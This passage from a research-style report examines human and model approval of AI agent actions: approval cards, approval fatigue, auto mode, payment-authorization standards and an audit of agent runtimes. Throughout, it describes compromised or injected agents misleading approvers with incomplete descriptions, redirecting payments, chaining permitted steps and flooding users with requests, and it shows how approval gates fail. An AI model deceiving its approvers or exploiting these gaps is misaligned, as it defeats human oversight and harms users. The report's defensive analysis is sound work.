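| Trusted display with the agent's explanation in a box | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted display without the explanation | Not reported here | 5% |

The 3% is a best case, since no person would compare every detail. The attacks in that 3% never reached the approver, because the gateway's policy allowed the actions without approval. With a time-based one-time code, 54% of attacks succeeded, which was no better than with the card written by the agent, because a code doesn't describe the action.

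For the approver that trusts the agent, the trusted display made no difference while the agent's explanation was on the screen, even in a box marked as untrusted. The display protected that approver again once the researchers removed the box. An operator could leave the explanation out, but users sometimes need to know why an agent is requesting an action. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway keeps the explanation collapsed until the user opens it.

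Real users presumably fall somewhere between these two programs, perhaps closer to the trusting one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), people noticed deception by a compromised agent in only 8.6% of cases after a general disclaimer, and in 25.0% when an alert interrupted them.

An accurate card can also show too little. Kodathala and colleagues tried one that displayed only the payee and the amount, much as European banks must. With an approver that read only the main fields and an agent that described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks succeeded with the short card, compared with 6% with the full card. The short card suits a bank transfer, but it can't show a harmful sentence in an email or an extra recipient.

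### Language models as approvers

Some developers let a second language model approve actions in place of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors in this role, with 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the trusted display.

In one request, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a blind copy to an outsider. The agent's description left out the blind copy, and all 15 models approved the request. When the approval card listed both recipients, all 15 refused. A more capable model could not have done much better with the first version, because what the description did say was accurate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best model at judging from the agent's description, caught only 52% of harmful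 requests.

With the trusted display, the models did worst when the attacker had replaced a visible value with another plausible one, catching 88% of these requests. The invoice is probably harder still, because a model that knows only that the user wants to pay a supplier can't tell which of two valid account numbers is right.

The trusted display also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The card displayed placeholder text instead of the actual contents of messages and files, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the model objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the real report. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

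Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of these models. That is reassuring about model approvers, but it doesn't show that people would ignore the explanation too. Model approvers also have a weakness of their own, because an accurate card may have to display an email or document that an attacker wrote, and that text could steer the model.

### The Bybit theft

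On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve the transfer. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Attackers tampered with the outside software that Bybit used to display and sign transactions. Bybit's employees thought they were making a routine transfer from a wallet kept offline for safety to one connected to the internet. At least three of them had to sign it (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). The screen showed what looked like a legitimate transfer to the intended destination (Wilson Center, *The Bybit Heist*). Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers saw the correct address (Blockworks, *$1.4B Bybit hack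 raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*).

This theft involved no AI agent or injected content, but it shows how little extra approvers help when they all rely on the same false description. If three people each miss one bad transfer in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. When one altered display misleads all of them, their mistakes are no longer independent, and requiring three signatures is little safer than requiring one.

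The signers in this case relied on the software meant to show them what they were signing, not on an agent's summary, and the attackers had changed that software. A trusted display is reliable only if no one has tampered with the software behind it. An agent gateway's approval page has the same point of failure.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check with different software on a separate, secure computer. The signers would compare its result with the one on the device that holds their signing key. For large payments, a gateway could similarly offer an independent app that reads the saved record and writes its own description. The app has to be separate software because opening the gateway's page on a second phone would repeat the same error. The Wilson Center also suggests delaying large withdrawals, which would give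 people time to notice a mistake before the money left.

### What an accurate card cannot fix

A thief can deceive the user instead of the agent. For example, someone posing as the supplier might email the user about a change of bank account, and the user might then tell the agent to pay 480 euros to the new account. The card will be accurate, and Irshad and colleagues' rules will not raise a warning, because the account and the amount both appear in the user's instruction. They acknowledge that their card cannot help here. The user would need to check the account another way, such as by phoning the supplier on a number they already had.

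The card also doesn't protect against harm that can happen without an approved action. An agent that reads a doctored page may give the user a false summary, and it can leak information just by visiting an attacker's web address.

Other actions are harmful only because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected content leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The approval card shows the correct file name and recipient, and the user has approved of sending the auditor a file, but the card doesn't show that this file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

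Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of card on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six harmless requests. Two-thirds of the harmful requests were of this cumulative kind.

| What the card showed | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| The exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
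| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% |

Exact details helped real people much less than the simulated approvers' results might suggest. Adding the original instruction and the history helped further. The benefit of stating the overall effect is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

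To write such a statement, the gateway must track where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records what the agent reads and writes, and treats a new file as derived from everything that went into it. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had a complete record of the agent's actions, but only 51 when parts of the record were missing.

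## Do people catch bad requests, and what happens when they are asked too often?

People miss many bad requests, and they seem to miss more as the number of requests grows. Measured miss rates range from about one in five to more than four in five, depending on what people had to check and how often something was wrong. Approval fatigue means becoming less careful after having to approve one request after another. Attackers were exploiting it in ordinary logins before AI agents became a concern.

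### Approval fatigue in logins

Many services have replaced typed codes with a login notification that the user approves or denies by tapping a button. This is quicker than copying six digits, and there is no code to read out to an impostor. But someone who has stolen the password can trigger notifications as often as the service allows, and they get in if the account's owner taps "Approve" even once, whether by mistake or to make the phone stop buzzing.

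An attacker got into the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. By Uber's account, the attacker had a contractor's password and repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. A better-protected channel or a stronger device would not have helped, because the request had reached the right person on the right phone.

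NIST calls these "authentication fatigue" attacks. Because of them, it no longer accepts a method in which the login page and the phone each display a number and the user confirms that the two match, since people can tap "Approve" without comparing them. NIST now requires the user to transfer the number from one device to the other, usually by typing it. Someone who didn't start the login doesn't see the login page, so they don't know what to type unless the attacker tells them the number.

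NIST doesn't accept picking the right number from a short list either, because people can guess. With three numbers to choose from, a random tap is right a third of the time, so someone who tapped at random on three requests would have about a 70% chance of letting the attacker in at least once. NIST also recommends limiting how many notifications a service sends after the last successful login.

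Number entry protects an agent's user less, because they are expecting requests and may have the laptop open. The number for the thief's payment would appear in the same place as the number for any other payment. Having to type it makes an accidental approval unlikely, but the user can do so without checking the account. A gateway could get more protection from the same effort by asking for the last four digits of the supplier's account number instead. The user would notice the mismatch if they took the digits from their own records, but not if they copied them from the approval card. This would be tedious for every small payment but might be reasonable for large ones.

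### Noticing a changed account number

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether bank customers check what they confirm. Participants played customers of a simulated online bank and confirmed each transfer with a code from a text message, which also gave the destination account number. In some transfers, the researchers changed that number, as malware on the customer's computer might.

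Attacks that changed at least five digits succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 61% for attacks that changed only one, according to *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), a news release from the researchers' university. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) gives the same rates but describes the larger change as half the digits.

The researchers considered the larger change the realistic one, presumably because a thief can rarely get an account whose number differs from the supplier's by only one digit. If injected content redirects one invoice payment in 100 and users miss 21% of the changes, the thief steals roughly one payment in 500.

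That estimate is probably too favorable, because the participants knew which account they meant to pay. In the invoice case, the user has only told the agent to pay the supplier and may never have seen the right number. Account numbers have also become longer. The changed numbers in the one-digit test had eight digits, and Alzomai and colleagues expected international account numbers, which can have up to 30, to make checking harder.

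They also thought that people could tolerate checking one transfer, but that checking every transfer would become tedious and lead to apathy. They proposed instead that the phone photograph the payment on the computer's screen, read the digits and compare them with the bank's message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the software read the photograph correctly 49 times.

Like dynamic linking, this would catch a payment altered after the customer entered it, but not the doctored invoice, because the laptop and the bank would both show the thief's account.

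### Reviewing what an agent has done

People also overlook mistakes when they review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent error, which the checks didn't catch, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

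Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent errors for which there were results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. A gateway would therefore gain little by asking approvers how sure they are. Time spent was a better sign of whether participants had caught the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

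A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, but they give operators reason to doubt that one alarming request will keep a user alert for the rest of the day.

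The more skilled programmers caught more of the silent errors, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One of the 12 people the researchers had interviewed earlier said they checked the agent's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Finding an error in code is harder than comparing two account numbers, so the 61% miss rate doesn't predict the rate for payments. The passing checks are a closer parallel, because if an approval card showed that a payment had passed all the gateway's checks, users might take this as a reason not to look at the account themselves.

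### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Oversight looks better in an experiment from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings. Every website used one of 16 manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or information hidden until late in a purchase. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to object.

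According to the paper's text, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. The largest gain was for settings chosen in advance, which people avoided 33% of the time alone and 80% when supervising. For forced registration, the rate fell from 40% to 25%. Each of these rates comes from only about 11 people.

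Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices and focus on whatever it was doing, and several looked only at the product it had selected. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

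An approval request may narrow attention in the same way, by focusing people on whether to make the payment rather than whether the invoice is genuine. However, participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly prompted them for confirmation, such as before placing an order. This is encouraging for approval gates, but eight recordings are too few for participants to tire of repeated requests.

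### Rare threats are harder to catch

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays of an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands, but 35% of those that tried to access passwords or other things outside the task.

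Players missed 52.5% of harmful commands that ran under a familiar name, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. The game displayed the command's real effect just above the request, and many players evidently hadn't read it.

Suspicion also led players to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked one harmless settings change 59% of the time.

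These players had chosen to play a game about spotting attacks, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas real users see very few. Players missed threats more often toward the end of each game, possibly because of fatigue, but Wauters points out that they may also have been rushing to beat the clock.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

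The testers had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may be only partly due to fatigue, since testers who approved everything quickly would probably have got through more requests. Anthropic was also comparing people's performance with that of a product it wanted them to adopt.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common the bad cases were | Share missed |
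|---|---|---|---|
| Wauters | Commands in a game | About one in three | About 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests from an office agent | One in two | 24% to 55%, depending on the card |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | One task in three had a silent error | 61% |
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One per session | 86% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but people did worst where they had least reason to expect a threat. An agent's user is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers. If one invoice payment in 100 goes to a thief, the user learns from approving the other 99 that checking is a waste of time.

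### What users do about constant requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests are harmless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so software shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time.

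The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Plans come up less often than individual steps, and they let users check whether the agent has understood the job, which users care about. Approving only the plan wouldn't let users check the account number in the invoice case, because the agent makes its plan before it opens the invoice.

Many users eventually turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

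Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That makes sense for code, since programmers can usually restore an earlier version, but it would not work for the 480 euros, which may be gone before the user can interrupt. The figures also come from a single product that asked for approval of each action by default, and some users may have been changing a setting they had never liked.

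When users turn off approval requests, agents can damage their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative requests to 31; some reports involved both. An uninformative request might show the name of a script but not which files it would delete. We can't tell from these reports how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't file reports when nothing happens.

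Michael and Roesner (2026) argue in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that the commercial agents they evaluated rely so heavily on asking for permission that users are likely to ignore warnings or grant too much. The usual alternative is to have a language model review actions instead of the user, but users may have little control over it.

### Letting software approve instead

In March, Anthropic announced an option that lets software make the permission decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It made the option available to all Claude Code users in July and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August. In October, it said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

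Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder.
2. A separate model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on every other action and errs toward blocking.
3. If it flags the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning at length.
4. If the answer is still no, the agent has to find a safer way to do the task.
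5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither can persuade it to approve an action.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. If either could have vetoed a command, they would have stopped 943, raising the share blocked by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

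Auto mode did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

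Like other model approvers, this one would probably have trouble detecting the doctored invoice, because it would receive the account number but not the invoice it came from.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Approving actions one at a time has another weakness, which checking each request more carefully can't fix. Steps that look harmless separately can add up to something the user ruled out, as when the agent sends the auditor a file of raw invoice data.

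Hossain and colleagues' Cumulative Consent Ledger is a card that states an action's overall effect and links it to the earlier steps behind it. Their study is weak evidence that the ledger beats a plain log of the same facts, because it had only 20 people per card. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people did equally badly with both cards, approving seven of 30 harmful requests with each.

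The extra information slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with a short description to 33 with the ledger and 39 with the log. Answering 50 requests a day would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 with the ledger. Participants also found the two detailed cards more demanding, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests with the ledger (86%, compared with 92% for the short description). A card this detailed is best kept for a few important decisions.

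The study provides little evidence about fatigue, because each volunteer made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit would become the main risk in real use, where violations are rare.

The software that tracks the earlier steps can also block an action without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models, each in 120 runs that contained attacks. The number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. The researchers suggest that software should settle the clear cases and ask a person when its records are incomplete, which would save the approver's attention for requests that need it.

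### When the agent keeps asking

A compromised agent can wear its user down with repeated requests, much as the attacker wore down Uber's contractor. Users can notice a login attack because the requests arrive when they aren't trying to log in, but an agent's requests arrive while it is doing work they asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents normally look for another way to finish a task after the user denies permission, so repetition isn't a reliable sign of an attack either.

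Kodathala and colleagues limited their gateway to one pending request per session and six calls a minute. It also merges identical requests and locks the agent out after three denials. They tested these limits with the simulated approver that reads only a card's main fields. Repeated requests always succeeded without the limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The rates for a one-time code were slightly higher, at 65% and 70%, because passing on the code involved an extra request.

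A short formula shows why the limits don't help more:

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance that the approver accepts a given bad request, and n is the number of requests the agent can make. If p is 20%, an agent succeeds almost 99% of the time with 20 attempts and 49% of the time with three. For an agent with three attempts to succeed only 10% of the time, the approver would have to accept no more than about 3.5% of bad requests, a lower rate than in any of the studies above.

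The formula assumes that p stays the same across requests. Fatigue would raise p each time, but a user who had just rejected a payment to a strange account might check the next request more carefully, which would lower it.

A gateway could lock the agent out after a single denial, which would keep the thief's chance at 20%. But users also deny requests for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong payment date, and would then have to unlock the agent before it could correct the mistake.

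### How often to ask

If every request makes the next one less effective, a gateway might protect users better by asking less. Kodathala and colleagues explored this in a simulation of ten-task sessions, in which each request made the approver more likely to accept the next:

| What needed approval | Sessions in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Everything | 35% |
| Only amounts and new payees | 31% |

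With the shortest list of questions, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval, and about six came from requests that the approver saw and wrongly accepted. The selective policy therefore kept the approver alert, but lost most of that advantage because some dangerous actions went unchecked.

All of these figures depend on an assumption about how quickly approvers tire, and changing that assumption changes the ranking of the policies. The gap between 35% and 31% is therefore no reason to prefer one policy. The results better support the more modest conclusion that sending fewer requests helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

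In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after many requests. If fewer requests kept the rate at 17%, a gateway that requested approval for only some actions would catch more dangerous ones than a gateway that requested it for everything, as long as its requests covered more than about 29% of the dangerous actions (5 divided by 17). This rough estimate assumes that fatigue caused the whole decline, which may not be true, and even 17% is a poor rate.

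Agents may need human approval for only a few of their actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because a model classified the calls without seeing the wider system around each agent. At that rate, a gateway that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt the user about eight times per 1,000 tool calls.

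Payments are less frequent still for most people. Much of the evidence on fatigue comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, whereas someone with ten invoices a month would get ten requests. The gateway could reduce this further by paying familiar accounts without asking, up to a limit. If eight of the ten invoices came from long-standing suppliers, the user would normally see two requests a month, both for accounts they had never paid. A doctored invoice from one of the long-standing suppliers would trigger a third request.

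## What do today's agent tools, payment schemes and standards provide?

Most agent products already pause for some actions. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. The published designs differ in who writes the approval card, where the user answers, and what the answer covers. Several handle one or two of these points well and leave the rest to the developer.

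### Approval through an authorization server

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the standard behind Auth0's approvals, predates today's agents. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as a bank teller authenticating a customer, or a shopper using their phone to authorize a payment at a till. The request starts on a device the user may not control, and the user answers on one they do.

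The invoice payment would go like this:

1. The agent's application sends the authorization server a request that identifies the user.
2. The server returns a request number with an expiry time, and contacts the user's phone.
3. The user proves their identity on the phone and agrees or refuses.
4. If the user agrees, the application receives an access token and presents it to the payment service.

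The request number must be practically impossible to guess. It works only for the application that made the request, and only until the application exchanges it for a token.

CIBA doesn't require the server to describe the payment. The application may supply a "binding message", a short text shown on both devices so that the user can tell both are handling the same transaction. The message can be just a random code, such as the standard's own example, "W4SCT". Comparing the codes helps the user avoid approving a stranger's request that arrives at the same moment, but it doesn't help with the doctored invoice, because the codes on the laptop and the phone would match even though the payment went to the thief.

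The companion standard, Rich Authorization Requests, adds structured details such as an amount and a payee. Kodathala and colleagues point out that those details still come from the application making the request, and that the result is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, not a user's signature. The payment service therefore has to compare each payment with the details the user approved.

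Developers can also leave out the details. In Auth0's sample code, the agent requests a permission called "example:trade", which identifies a type of action but not a specific trade. The sample builds the binding message from fixed wording and one of the tool's inputs, so the developer chooses which input the user sees. If the developer chose the supplier's name instead of the account number, the user wouldn't see the only detail that is wrong in the invoice payment.

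CIBA has an optional defense against unwanted requests, called a user code, which is a secret that the user gives the application each time. Without it, the server won't contact the phone, so strangers can't pester someone just because they know the person's phone number. The code would not stop a compromised agent, because the user would have typed it into the agent's chat. The standard forbids applications to store the code, but an attacker who controls the agent can ignore that rule.

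### Approval on a web page

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server provides tools and a client is the application that the user and the agent work in. A server that needs a secret from the user, such as a payment credential, must send the user to a web page instead of using a form in the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the client must show the page's full address and get the user's consent before opening it. The client must also open the page so that neither it nor the model can read what the user sees or types.

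The server's operator writes the page and the message that leads to it. If a gateway operated the server, its page could be a trusted display of the saved payment, but the protocol does not require that.

Developers could easily misread the client's "accept" reply, which means only that the user agreed to open the page. A server that treated it as approval would pay the thief before the user had seen any details. The server has to check its own records to find out whether the user has finished.

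It also has to check that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent triggered the request. Otherwise an attacker could send their own link to another customer, who might complete the step for the attacker. The protocol forbids links that log the user in automatically, since a malicious client could use one to impersonate the user.

Forms are much weaker. Kodathala and colleagues had a test server request approval for two payments, of 10 and 10,000, to different accounts. The two approval requests were byte-for-byte identical, and both payments ran after an "accept".

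These rules change quickly. In November 2025, MCP introduced the web-page mode, along with a notice telling the client when the user had finished. MCP has since removed that notice, according to its July 2026 change log. Four days earlier, the Agent Client Protocol (2026), another standard for agent software, had adopted the same two modes with an optional completion notice. A developer who follows last year's MCP guide might build a client that waits for a notice that no longer arrives.

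### Signed permission to buy

Payment companies also need evidence to use if a customer disputes a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides it through mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorized.

In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the contents and price of the order. The shopping agent then prepares one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, both tied to that order. It passes them to a "trusted surface", which shows them to the user and obtains the user's signature. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates before going ahead, and reject any that don't match the order.

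The trusted surface does not have to be on a separate device, and AP2 allows one company to fill every role, so the agent's own provider could run the surface. The approval then takes place outside the model, but an agent that operates the whole desktop might still be able to access the surface.

In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, AP2's checks rejected every attempt to alter what the user had signed. The sample approval card was less reliable because it showed the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signature covered the payee's identifier. Two different payees could therefore look the same on the card. The invoice poses a very similar problem, but AP2 may not apply to it, because an emailed invoice comes without a signed order unless the supplier also sells through a system that supports AP2.

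Both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent let the user either approve the final purchase or set limits in advance. A project description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, calls these the immediate and autonomous modes of Verifiable Intent. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final values and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the agent chooses the products. The user's signed limits specify the agent's cryptographic key, and the agent signs the final purchase with it.

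Under Mastercard's specification, the user has to complete a biometric step before an agent can buy anything, according to an article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The result is a tamper-resistant record that combines the user's identity, their instructions and the transaction. Mastercard has published the specification as open source and intends it to work with other payment networks.

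Signed limits reduce the damage from injected content but don't eliminate it. A misled agent could still buy a poor racket for $299, but it couldn't send the money to a shop the user hadn't named. A security analysis of AP2, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, argues that a valid signature doesn't show that the purchase was what the user wanted.

### Binding an action and leaving the screen to others

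Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks agents' actions against an organization's rules. Its approval protocol appears in ADR 0030, an architecture decision record that the project accepted on June 11, 2026. Kodathala and colleagues found it the strongest outside design they tested. The protocol's digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's advice can't replace a required human approval.

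The application that uses the toolkit still has to draw the card and decide where the user answers. A developer could put an accurate description on the user's phone or the agent's own summary in the chat, and either would follow ADR 0030. The approver doesn't sign anything, so the record is weaker evidence in a dispute than a passkey signature. The toolkit also left it to the application to limit the number of requests, and the testers were able to open 50 at once.

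The toolkit also has a smaller fault in how it writes decimal numbers. For three of five sample numbers, checking software written in another programming language would compute a different digest and refuse a legitimate action, which is the safer way to fail.

*Multi-Factor Authentication for AI Agents* (Vyas and Bhattacharya, 2026), a June 2026 disclosure from Visa, sketches a system that first sends the agent a challenge and checks its response. If the request needs more verification, the system sends a link over a second channel and waits for a reply. Kodathala and colleagues identify the document as a defensive publication, which companies use to stop others from patenting an idea, so it isn't evidence that Visa has built or tested the system.

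Answering the challenge shows at most that the expected agent is making the request, and a compromised agent could still answer it. The protection therefore depends on the link, which would fail for the same reason as an emailed code if it went to an inbox that the agent manages. Kodathala and colleagues describe the final step as a push approval that signs a summary of the request. That summary would have to include the account number.

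### How the designs compare

| Design | Who writes the approval card | Where the user answers | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests | The requesting application supplies the details | A separate device, usually a phone | The details in the request, if the payment service checks them |
| MCP's web-page mode | The operator of the tool's server | A web page outside the client | Whatever the server has saved with the request |
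| AP2 | The trusted surface, from content the agent prepared | The trusted surface, on any device | One signed order, or limits on future ones |
| Verifiable Intent | The app that collects the user's confirmation | That app, with a biometric step | Final values, or limits on what the agent may buy |
| ADR 0030 | The application that uses the toolkit | Wherever that application chooses | One exact action, once |
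| Visa's disclosure | The verifying system, as a summary | A link or push message on a second channel | The summarized request |

The second column matters most for an operator worried about doctored invoices, because binding can't correct an account number that was already wrong when the user agreed.

### What an audit of ten runtimes found

Many developers use none of these designs and rely on the approval feature in their agent runtime, the software that runs the model and its tools. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes in October 2026. They ran nine with a script in place of the model, so that the results wouldn't depend on a particular model's behavior, and reviewed the code of the tenth.

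They could measure binding in eight cases, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In the four failures, the action could change after approval, for instance because whoever resumed the paused agent could supply different details. In the 480-euro example, the user would approve a payment to the supplier's account, but the runtime would send the money to the thief's.

Researchers tested seven agent runtimes for repeated approval requests and found that none limited the number of requests. In five of the seven, a single turn by the model raised 20 pending approvals. By the researchers' reading, none of the ten runtimes they examined produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

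Eight cases are too few to estimate how many agents in use have these weaknesses. The audit also left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three widely used coding tools. It covered only what each runtime provides by default. A developer could close several of the gaps by storing the approved action separately and letting only a trusted service resume the agent.

The results will also go out of date quickly. The researchers retested one runtime in three releases because an earlier public report had listed only older versions as vulnerable to substitution after approval. The newest release still allowed substitution, though it had fixed a simpler flaw that let the same approval work twice. A developer would do better to repeat such tests after each upgrade than to rely on a list of affected versions.

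### Drafts and official guidance

Several people have proposed standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a receipt for a person's approval of one exact action before it runs. According to the proposal, existing records can establish that an event occurred or that a computer is trustworthy, but not that a named person agreed. In *Assurance Governor*, Zagarella (2026) argues that a plain yes or no is too crude for risky actions. Under that proposal, an agent needs more assurance before taking a riskier action, and the system keeps proof of why it required a given level. Kodathala and colleagues mention another draft, which recommends CIBA for human confirmation.

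The first two are individual drafts from August 2026, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after about six months unless its author renews it.

OWASP lists false approval descriptions as an attack called "Lies in the Loop", and Verifiable Intent uses FIDO Alliance standards for its biometric step. Some governments have set rules for their own staff. The Western Australian Government's *ADR 011* (2026), accepted in July, requires explicit human approval before an AI tool takes a high-impact action.

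### Choosing which actions need approval

Cloud companies give more practical advice. Their documents show what they recommend to customers, not how well it works.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting an agent read without approval, asking one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. These conditions may include several reviewers or an out-of-band channel. The rules can also depend on the time of day, the location of the request and recent anomalies.

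AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision about risk if it reads the untrusted content behind the request. Text in a doctored invoice could lead such a model to classify the payment as routine, and then no one would receive an approval request. That text can't change a fixed rule such as "ask about every new account".

A gateway also needs a rule for tools it doesn't recognize, because otherwise each new tool would go unchecked until somebody classified it. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway always asks for approval when nobody has defined a tool's inputs.

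Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* similarly recommends asking only about actions with meaningful consequences, and showing the user all of an action's inputs. Its sample code for actions that need several approvers rejects a second vote under the same name. But the software that calls the approval function supplies that name, so an agent that could call the function might vote under several names. A real system would first have to establish who was voting.

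AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, because a bare description of the action can turn review into a formality. But in Kodathala and colleagues' trials, an accurate card did not help a simulated approver that trusted the agent's explanation. Their gateway keeps the explanation collapsed until the reviewer opens it, which is a reasonable compromise.

### Limits on standing permissions

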